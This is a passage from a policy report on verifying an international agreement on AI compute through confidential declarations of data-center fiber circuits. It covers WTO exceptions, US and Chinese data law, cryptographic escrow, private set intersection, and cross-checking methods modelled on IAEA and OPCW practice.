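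WTO panels have interpreted the same wording in the rules on goods. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit traffic, but it held that panels can decide whether an emergency exists. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that steel tariffs were taken during such an emergency. The United States, which insists that each country judges its own security, appealed. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear new appeals since December 2019, so the ruling has no legal force. A government that cut circuits to a country outside the agreement could lose a similar case without ever having to change its policy, though the country it cut off might retaliate anyway.

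States could reduce the risk in advance. The security exception also covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution would protect the restrictions, though any of the five permanent members could veto it. The WTO can also grant a waiver, as it did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme that bars trade in rough diamonds with countries outside it. A waiver formally needs approval from three-quarters of the members, but the WTO normally decides by consensus, so a country that had rejected the compute agreement could delay it. A reporting duty that applied equally to all carriers probably wouldn't need a waiver.

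## How could circuit declarations be kept confidential?

If a complete list of a country's AI circuits were stolen, an AI company's rivals could see where the company was expanding and how soon. A saboteur could pick out the cables whose loss would do the most damage, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which military sites use which data centers. A confidentiality system therefore has to protect customers' business secrets, state secrets and the cables themselves, while letting the treaty body see enough to do its job.

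### Customer records in US law

American carriers already have to keep this kind of information private. Section 222 of the Communications Act (titled *Privacy of customer information* in the U.S. Code) protects facts about the "quantity, technical configuration, type, destination, location, and amount of use" of a customer's service. The declaration form proposed earlier covers nearly the same facts. The number of fiber pairs is a quantity, the lit capacity is part of the technical configuration, and the two AI facilities are the location and destination.

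A carrier may disclose these facts if the law requires it or the customer approves, so the domestic reporting law described earlier would permit disclosure. Until Congress passed such a law, carriers could rely on customer approval. A carrier must give a customer's records to anyone the customer names in a written request, and each AI facility could sign such a request when it enters the chip register.

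Information that one carrier gets from another is harder to release. Under Section 222, the receiving carrier may use it only to provide the service, and this rule has no stated exception for disclosures required by law. A law requiring circuit declarations should therefore say that it overrides the rule. Section 222 covers only telecommunications carriers, so it probably doesn't apply to a railway that leases out dark fiber. The railway would have to check its contracts instead, but these usually allow disclosures that the law compels.

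Section 222 doesn't bind the government offices that receive the data. The 2006 statute implementing the Additional Protocol exempts companies' nuclear reports from freedom-of-information requests, and a law requiring circuit declarations would need the same exemption. The national authority could still publish totals, much as section 222 lets carriers release combined data that identifies no customer. But in a country with only two AI facilities, even a total could reveal the link between them.

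### State filings under Chinese law

Chinese law looks more restrictive. Under Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project), companies and individuals may not give data stored in mainland China to foreign justice or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Regulators can fine a company up to 1 million yuan for a violation, or up to 5 million (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious.

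A filing by the state itself should comply with this article. Carriers would report to a Chinese office, and the ban applies to organizations and individuals, not to the authorities that grant approval. Under the same article, those authorities handle foreign requests in line with treaties China has joined. A treaty body may not count as a foreign law enforcement institution. But a carrier that answered an inspector's questions directly would risk breaking the ban, so the agreement should route the answers through the national authority.

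The law also restricts exports of "important data", which government departments define in their own catalogs. A large carrier's circuit records could well be in one of these catalogs. In serious cases, a company that illegally sends such data abroad faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan, according to the Chinese text below DigiChina's translation. Government bodies must protect the commercial secrets they learn and may not pass them on illegally. China would therefore need a legal basis for its filing, such as a law carrying out the treaty.

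The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) covers broad categories of secrets, including those about defense, science and technology, and economic development. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which compares the Chinese text with earlier versions, shows that the 2024 revision newly required government bodies to give extra protection to data that becomes a state secret only when combined. A list of every lease between data centers in China could therefore be a state secret, even if each lease is an ordinary business record.

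Such a list could still leave the country lawfully. The 2010 version of the state secrets law required a body sharing state secrets with foreigners to get approval from a central government department or a province and sign a secrecy agreement with the recipient. The 2024 version requires only that the body follow the relevant state rules. China could write a rule for treaty filings, but an official who sent the list before then would have little protection. The state can therefore comply with both laws if it authorizes the filing first.

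The statute also covers secrets that China must keep under its obligations to other countries, so it could protect their circuit declarations if the treaty body gave China copies.

### Exact routes stay at home

In April 2022, saboteurs cut several long-distance fiber cables around Paris in a single night. Anyone planning a similar attack would want to know a cable's exact route and where its backup runs in the same trench.

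The FCC now collects that kind of detail for undersea cables without publishing it. The FCC's *The Office of International Affairs Provides Filing Instructions* (2026) gave existing license holders until 8 September to submit coordinates for the full length of each cable, including the foreign end. The file must show the manhole where the cable comes ashore, the station that houses the terminal equipment and, where available, the water and burial depths. The rules in the FCC's *Second Erratum* (2025) exclude exact cable locations from routine public inspection.

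The FCC may give relevant federal agencies the locations of landing stations and other cable equipment, according to a rule reprinted on CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal regulations. The 2025 cable order also lets the FCC share confidential capacity figures with the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the committee that reviews foreign involvement in telecoms. The FCC doesn't have to notify the companies first, although its general rules would otherwise require it to.

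A company that wants confidential treatment for its route file must tick a box, upload a redacted copy and file a public request. A law requiring circuit declarations should make confidentiality automatic, so that forgetting a form does not leave a cable's route unprotected.

The treaty body needs much less information than the FCC collects. It has to know which buildings a circuit connects, but rarely the cable's exact route. The national authority could keep the route and the locations of amplifier huts, and show them to inspectors at its own office if a question arose. Similarly, under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, a state can ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive plant designs on the state's premises instead of taking copies away.

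### Secrecy rules in existing treaties

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, keep a site safe or stop the spread of information useful for making weapons. The state can name in its declaration the places where managed access may apply. But these limits on access must not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that a place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

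The agreement could also protect confidentiality during inspections of a carrier's equipment room. It could let the carrier cover customers' names and forbid inspectors to connect any device that reads traffic. Inspectors would still have to be able to follow the declared fiber from the wall to the equipment, because they could not verify the declaration if the carrier covered the fiber too.

Article 15 of the protocol requires the IAEA to have strict rules for handling information it already holds, terms of employment that bind staff to secrecy, and procedures for suspected leaks. The IAEA's Board approves and periodically reviews these rules.

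The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The treaty body, the OPCW, may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and its staff may see confidential data only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. That would be too short for some circuit data, since China's law allows even its lowest class of secret to stay classified for up to ten years. If a staff member leaks confidential data, the head of the OPCW can lift that person's immunity from prosecution, but the OPCW isn't liable, so a company whose plans had leaked would have to seek compensation from someone else.

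The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member routine access to the other members' declarations, whereas the IAEA generally does not share a state's declaration with other states. Sharing lets governments check one another, but it creates more places from which a declaration can leak. The IAEA's practice seems the better default for circuit declarations. The treaty body could tell other members whether a state had filed and whether questions remained open, without showing them the entries.

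Even so, nuclear declarations have leaked. In July 2016 the Associated Press published details of Iran's long-term plan for uranium enrichment, which Iran had given the IAEA in confidence as part of its declaration under the protocol. The news agency said it got the document from a diplomat, while the head of Iran's nuclear program said he assumed the IAEA had leaked it. A treaty body could make such disputes easier to settle by putting a hidden mark in each copy of a declaration to show who received it.

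Governments also worry about spying by inspectors. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. A government asked to open its telecom buildings to foreigners would remember that case.

### A sealed declaration

Cryptography lets a state fix the contents of its declaration now and reveal them later, one entry at a time. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes such a system designed for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of North Korean nuclear sites, but North Korea would have seen the list as a set of bombing targets. Glaser and Philippe had proposed a similar escrow for warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017).

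The system relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backward from the string to the text or find a second text that gives the same string. Suppose Ruritania has three circuits:

| Circuit | End points | Lit capacity |
|---|---|---|
| P | AI facilities A-12 and A-27 | 3,200 Gbit/s |
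| Q | AI facility A-27 and facility B-5 in Arcadia | 800 Gbit/s |
| R | AI facility A-12 and a warehouse at 9 Canal Street | 1,600 Gbit/s |

Ruritania would seal the list and later open entry R as follows:

1. It adds a long random number to each entry and hashes the result, which gives h(P), h(Q) and h(R). An empty fourth slot gives h(0).
2. It hashes the strings in pairs. The first pair, h(P) and h(Q), gives h(PQ), and the second, h(R) and h(0), gives h(R0).
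3. It hashes h(PQ) and h(R0) together. The result, called the root, is the only thing that Ruritania files. A typical root is 256 bits long, or 64 characters.
4. Months later, the treaty body asks about the warehouse. Ruritania hands over entry R, its random number, h(0) and h(PQ).
5. The treaty body repeats the calculation. If its answer equals the root on file, entry R was in the original list and nobody has changed it since. The treaty body has learned nothing about P or Q.

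The random numbers prevent anyone from guessing entries by hashing every plausible one and looking for matches. This would otherwise be easy, because a country with 200 AI facilities has only 19,900 possible pairs of them. Opening an entry takes little data even in a long list. With 4,000 circuits, the state would have to supply 12 strings, totaling 384 bytes.

The treaty body needs a way to ask about a circuit without knowing whether it is on the list. Philippe and colleagues solve this by covering a map of North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and giving each point its own slot. Most slots contain a sealed statement that there is no site at that point. If an inspector names a point, the state must open its slot and show whether it contains a site. For circuits, each slot could stand for a pairing of one AI facility with one point on the map. A country of North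 Korea's size with 200 AI facilities would need about 30 million slots, which an ordinary computer can handle. The agreement would have to limit the number of questions, or the treaty body could reconstruct the list by asking about every slot.

A state can also reveal an entry in stages. Ruritania could reveal the end points first, and the data rate and customer only if the end points raised questions. Each new filing could include a hash of the previous one, so that the state couldn't later change its earlier filings. This would help with a circuit leased for only three months, because its entry would stay fixed after the lease ended.

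Governments would have to agree on a hash function, and each might distrust a function chosen by another. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the result is secure as long as at least one of them is. The United States and China could each contribute their own national standard.

Sealing causes more difficulty for circuits than for weapons sites, because the treaty body wants to know which facilities form a network, and it can't add up capacities or trace a chain of links through entries it can't read. More advanced methods might help a little. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that hidden data satisfies a rule without revealing the data. A state could use such a proof to show that no two AI facilities in its sealed list had more than 1 Tbit/s between them,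 though the proof would apply only to the circuits in the list.

A sealed entry can still be false. If Ruritania wrote 800 Gbit/s for circuit P instead of 3,200, the calculation would still work, and only a check at the site could reveal the false figure. The treaty body could open entries at random and check them on site. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a similar method for missile limits, in which public random numbers determine which silos a state must show to be empty. If 5 percent of 4,000 entries were false, opening 60 of them would turn up at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time. If only one entry were false, the chance of finding it would be 1.5 percent.

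A missing circuit is even harder to detect. If Ruritania left out circuit R, the root would look just as valid. The treaty body could discover the omission only if it already suspected the warehouse and asked about it. Philippe and colleagues accept this limit and rely on special inspections, in which inspectors visit suspected places that aren't in the sealed list.

For most circuits, an ordinary confidential filing would be more useful than a sealed one. Sealing suits details that the treaty body seldom needs, such as a customer's upgrade plans. It could also help in the first year or two, when states may not yet trust the treaty body with a full list.

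### Comparing two lists in private

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Companies already use it. Google, for example, has used it to measure how many people who saw an advertisement later bought the product.

Suppose Interline, the carrier, lists circuits P, Q and R, but the AI company Nimbus lists only P and Q. The authority wants to find the difference without reading the entries that agree. Both companies turn each entry into a number by the same public method. Interline then raises its numbers to a secret power and sends them to Nimbus, which raises them to a secret power of its own. Nimbus's numbers go through the same two steps in the opposite order. The order makes no difference to the result:

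(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a

In this small example, Interline's secret power is 5 and Nimbus's is 7. After each step, the companies divide the result by 47 and keep only the remainder.

| Circuit | Starting number | Interline's list after power 5 | Interline's list after both | Nimbus's list after power 7 | Nimbus's list after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 32 | 7 | 34 | 7 |
| Q | 3 | 8 | 12 | 25 | 12 |
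| R | 6 | 21 | 37 | Not listed | Not listed |

The authority receives only the final numbers, which are 7, 12 and 37 from Interline's list and 7 and 12 from Nimbus's. Since 37 has no match, the authority asks Interline to reveal the entry behind it. The authority never sees P or Q. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can work out the secret powers.

Interline and Nimbus already know about the circuits they share, so the method mainly hides the details of those circuits from the authority. It could be more useful between governments. Ruritania and Arcadia could compare their lists of cross-border circuits, and each would have to explain only the entries missing from the other's list.

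The method works only if both companies make identical entries. If Interline wrote 3,200 Gbit/s and Nimbus wrote 3.2 Tbit/s for the same circuit, their numbers wouldn't match. Interline also doesn't know the data rate on dark fiber. The companies should therefore match only facts they both know, such as the register numbers of the facilities, the number of fiber pairs and the month the lease began.

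A dishonest participant could also add invented circuits to its list to find out whether the other side had them. Requiring both sides to seal their lists first would stop them from changing their guesses between rounds. Sealing the lists wouldn't prevent guesses in the opening round, so the authority should be able to demand proof that a listed circuit exists.

The comparison also cannot reveal a circuit that both parties leave out. If Interline had agreed to hide the warehouse link, both lists would have contained only P and Q, and the authority would have found that they matched.

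## How would declarations be cross-checked?

A circuit declaration may describe a circuit incorrectly, for example by giving 800 Gbit/s for a link that carries 3,200, or it may leave the circuit out. Inspectors can test a description by examining the circuit at the address on the form, but they have no address for an omitted circuit. A check that works well on wrong descriptions may therefore not detect omissions.

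### Two reports of one circuit

Two-ended matching compares two separate reports of the same circuit, one from the carrier or fiber owner and one from the AI facility. The national authority would do it in five steps:

1. Both companies file by the same date, without seeing each other's forms.
2. The authority joins entries that give the same end points and starting month.
3. It compares the other fields, allowing a small tolerance on data rates.
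4. It lists the entries that have no partner.
5. It asks both companies about each difference, without telling either what the other wrote.

The table shows how this might turn out for Interline, the Ruritanian carrier, and Nimbus, the cloud company that runs facilities A-12 and A-27.

| Result | Possible innocent cause | What the authority asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Both list the circuit with the same details | None needed | Nothing, unless the entry falls into a random sample |
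| Interline lists two fiber pairs and Nimbus lists one | Nimbus counted only the lit pair | The lease and a recount |
| Only Interline lists the circuit | One of Nimbus's tenants ordered it | The tenant's name and contract |
| Only Nimbus lists the circuit | Interline never received the facility's register number | Interline's lease records |

Nimbus's figure of 3.2 Tbit/s would have no second source, because the circuit runs on dark fiber. Someone would have to check it at the equipment.

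### Nuclear shipments and receipts

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA may carry out a limited version of this check by asking an importing state to confirm another state's declared export of nuclear equipment. Under the IAEA guidelines, the agency can identify the exporter's entry by country, declaration number and entry number, so that both governments look up the same shipment.

Importers have little paperwork under this rule because they report only when the IAEA asks. But the IAEA can check only what the exporter declares. If the exporter leaves out a shipment, the IAEA has no entry to ask the importer about. An importer that sees the exporter's figures can also confirm them without checking its own records.

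The shipper and the recipient of nuclear material both routinely report transfers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.34 Inventory change reports* requires American companies to identify each batch, the date, the shipper and the recipient. The shipper must file by the end of the next working day and the recipient within 10 days, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 75.34*.

The IAEA then tries to pair every shipment with a receipt, a process it calls transit matching. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agency received records of about 500,000 domestic and foreign transfers a year. Its software automatically matched about 95 percent of the domestic transfers but only 25 percent of the foreign ones. If nine in ten transfers were domestic, staff would have had about 60,000 left to match by hand.

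Most of those 60,000 would be reporting problems rather than lost uranium. Facilities may use different codes for the same material. Gilligan notes that the nuclear-weapon states report transfers voluntarily, while states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must report them, so a shipper may report a transfer that the receiver chooses not to report. At a workshop on the problem, officials practiced on cases from an invented country. In one, the country had reported an export, but the ship had mechanical trouble and returned without delivering it.

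The IAEA regularly sends states lists of unmatched transfers to explain. Gilligan and colleagues warn against leaving these open for "months, years, or even decades", because older cases are harder to resolve. They also recommend that a receiver report the shipper's batch name and weight, then file a correction if its own measurement differs. This makes automatic matching easier, but the shipper's weight remains unconfirmed until the receiver weighs the material.

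For circuits, the two companies should share an identification number but not their figures. The carrier would assign the number when it signs the lease, and both companies would put it on their forms. Each would count the fiber pairs from its own records.

The difference between 95 and 25 percent also shows that a high match rate is not necessarily strong evidence. Domestic reports are easier to match because they follow one country's rules, and its authority may correct them before the IAEA sees them. Reports from two countries are harder to match, but they are better evidence when they agree because no single government prepared both.

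### Chemical exports and imports

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member declares how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it traded with every other member in the previous year. The OPCW compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes two kinds of mismatch. Either one state declares a transfer that the other doesn't, or both declare it but their figures differ by more than a threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals.

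The table combines figures from the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018), the OPCW (2019), the Stimson Center and the OPCW (2025).

| Year of trade | Transfers compared | Mismatches | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 767 | 517 | 67% | 85 |
| 2017 | 829 | 546 | 66% | 83 |
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The shares for 2014 and 2015 were 68 and 69 percent. If circuit declarations had a similar mismatch rate, a country with 2,000 circuits would have about 1,400 mismatches to explain each year, and nobody would have time to look for the few that mattered.

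The most common causes of mismatches for 2015 were differences in how countries applied the reporting rules and collected the data, according to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017). The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists individual causes, most of which have a close equivalent for circuits.

| Cause in chemical trade | Equivalent for circuits | How the OPCW resolves it |
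|---|---|---|
| Kilograms entered as tonnes, or a decimal comma read as a thousands separator | Gbit/s entered as Tbit/s | The state amends its declaration |
| Wrong chemical named | Wrong register number for a building | The state amends one or more entries |
| Shipment left in December and arrived in January | Lease began in December and first use in January | The OPCW subtracts the amount from both years' mismatches |
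| One country counts weaker mixtures than the other | One country counts shared services with a guaranteed data rate and the other doesn't | No change if the stricter country follows its own law |
| Transit country named as the destination | Exchange named as the far end | The state names the final destination |
| No cause found | Both companies stand by their figures | Each state confirms its figure, and the mismatch remains |

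An example in the guidance shows how a correction can leave part of a gap unexplained. State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to state B, which declares imports of only 20 tonnes. State A checks its records and finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical. The gap shrinks from 35 tonnes to 15, which is below the threshold, so the OPCW stops counting it as a mismatch even though nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes. A fixed tolerance of 1 Tbit/s for circuits could similarly hide a link large enough for some training runs, so the tolerance should be a small percentage of the declared rate.

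The OPCW has tried several ways to reduce the mismatches, but the overall rate has hardly changed. In 2017 it began giving each mismatch a code, so that governments could discuss it without mentioning classified details. That year, the 33 most traded chemicals also received their own international customs codes. The OPCW has also brought officials from 16 countries together to compare ways of resolving mismatches (OPCW (2025)).

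Matching works much better for Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. Both governments reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the receiver reported the other (OPCW). These transfers are few, and both governments must notify the OPCW of each one at least 30 days in advance. Schedule 2 and 3 declarations instead give yearly totals that each country compiles from many companies. The comparison supports the earlier proposal to list circuits one by one, with advance notice for the largest.

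### Checking a random sample

Two companies can agree on a false figure, so inspectors should check some of the entries that match as well as the ones that don't. Suppose a state declares 2,000 circuits, 10 of them falsely, and inspectors check 200 at random. Each false entry has a 90 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all ten is about 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one.

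Inspectors would have to check about 520 entries to raise that chance to 95 percent. The calculation also assumes that they recognize every false entry they check. If they recognized only 80 percent of them, 200 checks would have a 57 percent chance of success.

Sampling entries from the declaration does not help inspectors find omissions, because a circuit that isn't listed can't be selected. Even if they checked every entry in a declaration of 2,000 circuits and found them all accurate, they would not know whether the state had left out another 50.

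Inspectors could partly solve this problem by choosing buildings at random instead of entries. Suppose the state has 200 AI facilities and ten of them each have an undeclared circuit. If inspectors visited 20 facilities at random and accounted for every fiber at each, they would have about a 66 percent chance of visiting at least one of the ten. Each visit would take longer than checking a single entry, but it would test both whether the entries are accurate and whether the list is complete. This method still wouldn't reveal a link between two buildings that are both missing from the chip register.

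Inspectors would find plenty to correct even in honest declarations. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 200 of about 5,000 eligible industrial sites and recommended in 108 cases that the declaration include more information. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention. Inspectors also went to three plants that weren't subject to inspection, because of errors in declarations.

### Estimating what both lists missed

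The authority can also use two lists to estimate how many circuits are missing from both. Suppose carriers list 400 circuits at a country's AI facilities, the facilities list 380, and 361 appear on both lists. The authority then knows of 400 + 380 − 361 = 419 different circuits.

The facilities listed 361 of the carriers' 400 circuits, or about 90 percent. If they listed the same share of all circuits, the total would be:

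400 × 380 / 361 ≈ 421

About two circuits are therefore missing from both lists, though the number could plausibly range from none to about five. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next.

Clerical mismatches have to be resolved before the formula is applied. If only 30 percent of the carriers' entries matched an entry on the other list, as in the chemical declarations, there would be 120 matches. The formula would then give a total of 1,267 circuits, with 607 missing from both lists, and nearly all of those 607 would result from clerical errors.

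The method also requires the two lists to be independent, meaning that a carrier's failure to list a circuit does not make the facility more likely to miss it too. That assumption fails when carriers and facilities answer to the same government. Suppose the government tells both to leave out the same 30 circuits. The true total is now about 451, but the lists still contain 400 and 380 entries, with 361 in common, so the formula still gives 421. It would also give 421 if the government had told them to leave out 300.

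The lists can depend on each other even without a government order. Carriers would learn which buildings are AI facilities mainly from the companies that run them, so if a company forgot to pass on a facility's register number, the carrier might omit the circuit too. That company and the carrier could also misread the same instruction. These shared errors make the estimate too low. A treaty body could use a high estimate as a reason to inspect, but it should not treat a low one as evidence that the declaration is complete, especially in a country where the state controls the carriers.

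### Sources outside the filer's control

To find circuits missing from both lists, the treaty body needs sources that the filer's government doesn't control. The main ones, in order of independence, are foreign carriers, foreign equipment makers, inspectors and whistleblowers.

The treaty body can compare the declarations from the two ends of an international circuit. A carrier in Arcadia has its own contract for a circuit to Ruritania, and Ruritania's government can't order that carrier to leave the circuit out of its declaration. If Arcadia declares the circuit and Ruritania doesn't, the treaty body has found an omission. This check is strongest between countries that have little reason to protect each other. It doesn't work for a link within one country, such as the one between A-12 and A-27, because no foreign carrier is involved.

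Equipment makers abroad are nearly as independent, although they may not want to upset a large customer. National sales totals would help little because ordinary telecom networks need the same equipment. Records of sales to a single company would be more useful. Nimbus declares four channels between A-12 and A-27, which require eight transponders. If a manufacturer's records showed that it had sold 32 transponders to Nimbus, the treaty body could ask where the other 24 were. They might be spares or serve another declared route. In a country that makes its own transponders, as China does, the government might control these records too.

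Site inspectors work for the treaty body, but the host government controls when they arrive and which rooms they enter. Inspections are therefore less independent than foreign records, though they can check the most. At A-12, inspectors might find a cable with 48 strands coming through the wall. Declared circuits use ten, ordinary internet service uses two, and 30 end in a tray with nothing connected to them. The operator would have to explain the other six. The treaty body can't keep accounts of data, but it can count every strand at a building's wall, though the count is valid only for the day of the visit.

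Whistleblowers are the least independent of the four because they usually work for the filer, which can dismiss them, and live under a government that may prosecute them. They are also the most likely to know why a circuit is missing. Syria shows how much insiders can add and how long inspectors may wait for them. Its government fell in December 2024, and Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records that from March 2025 the OPCW visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former chemical weapons experts and collected over 6,000 documents. An agreement can't rely on a change of government, so it needs a secure channel for reports and protection for the people who make them.

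Satellite images, building permits and public route maps are also independent of the circuit declaration, but they are less specific. An image may show a new building or a trench while workers are digging it. A permit may name the company that laid the cable, and a map may show that the cable passes two AI facilities. None of these sources shows who leases a particular fiber strand or whether it is lit, so they are useful mainly for deciding where to ask questions.

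### From a query to a finding

Most mismatches should end with a correction. The nuclear safeguards system handles unresolved mismatches in stages. The IAEA's safeguards rules from the 1960s (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies) required states to clarify their reports when asked. Under the Additional Protocol, a state normally gets a chance to resolve a question before inspectors use complementary access. If the IAEA's Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the agency's statute requires the Board to report the matter to the UN Security Council.

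A compute agreement could use the same stages with fixed time limits:

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The treaty body identifies the circuit, and the state answers | 20 days |
| Correction | The state files a new entry with the contract or equipment log that supports it | 10 days |
| Access | Inspectors visit the equipment room and examine records | 2 days from the request |
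| Report | Inspectors write up their findings, and the state comments | 14 days |
| Decision | The governing board decides whether the state has complied | 30 days |

The whole process would take 76 days. The OPCW allows states 90 days just to answer one request for clarification (OPCW), which is almost as long as the 100-day training run that Epoch AI modeled. American companies get 15 days to answer the IAEA's questions about nuclear reports, so a 20-day deadline would leave the national authority some time to review a company's answer.

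If a state missed a deadline, the case should move to the next stage automatically, because a state could otherwise keep answering questions and correcting its declaration for years. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013. The OPCW raised 26 issues about its initial declaration and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research and development facilities, and activities involving six chemical warfare agents (OPCW).

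In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, but the declaration was still incomplete when the government fell. In May 2026, with a new government in place, the OPCW was still trying to verify it (OPCW, 2026). That July the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a draft decision on restoring Syria's rights, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

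Each amendment brought useful information but also confirmed that the previous version was incomplete. Under a compute agreement, a second major correction at the same AI facility could automatically lead to a visit, even if the state had met every deadline. Small corrections shouldn't count, or companies would have a reason not to report their own mistakes.

### Clerical error or concealment?

Clerical errors often follow a pattern. If one company's figure is exactly 1,000 times another's, somebody probably confused gigabits with terabits. A factor of eight suggests that somebody confused bits with bytes. The same error will usually appear in the other entries from the company that made it, and its contracts and equipment logs will show the correct number. Clerical error is a much weaker explanation if it fits only one circuit or is inconsistent with the company's records.

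The direction of the errors also matters. Careless typing should overstate capacity about as often as it understates it, so the probability that ten unrelated typing errors would all understate it is about 1 in 1,024. But a shared misunderstanding can skew every figure in the same direction. For example, companies that wrongly left unlit capacity out of their reports to the FCC would all have reported too little. The treaty body should therefore ask what caused the errors before it draws conclusions from their direction.

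The two-list estimate provides another test. In the earlier example, ordinary carelessness would leave about two circuits off both lists. If inspectors later found twelve, separate accidents would be very unlikely to explain them. The treaty body would then look for a common cause, such as an unclear instruction on the form or an order from the government. If the missing circuits were a random mix of large and small links, an unclear instruction would be more plausible. If most of them connected sites just below the cap, inspectors would have good reason to suspect an order.

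A declaration that omits a circuit is incomplete, and the governing board should be able to find it so without deciding whether the omission was intentional. That finding would oblige the state to correct the declaration and accept a visit. A finding of deliberate concealment should require further evidence, such as altered records, testimony from staff or an unexplained refusal of access. If the board could only accuse a government of cheating or do nothing, it would probably do nothing in most doubtful cases.
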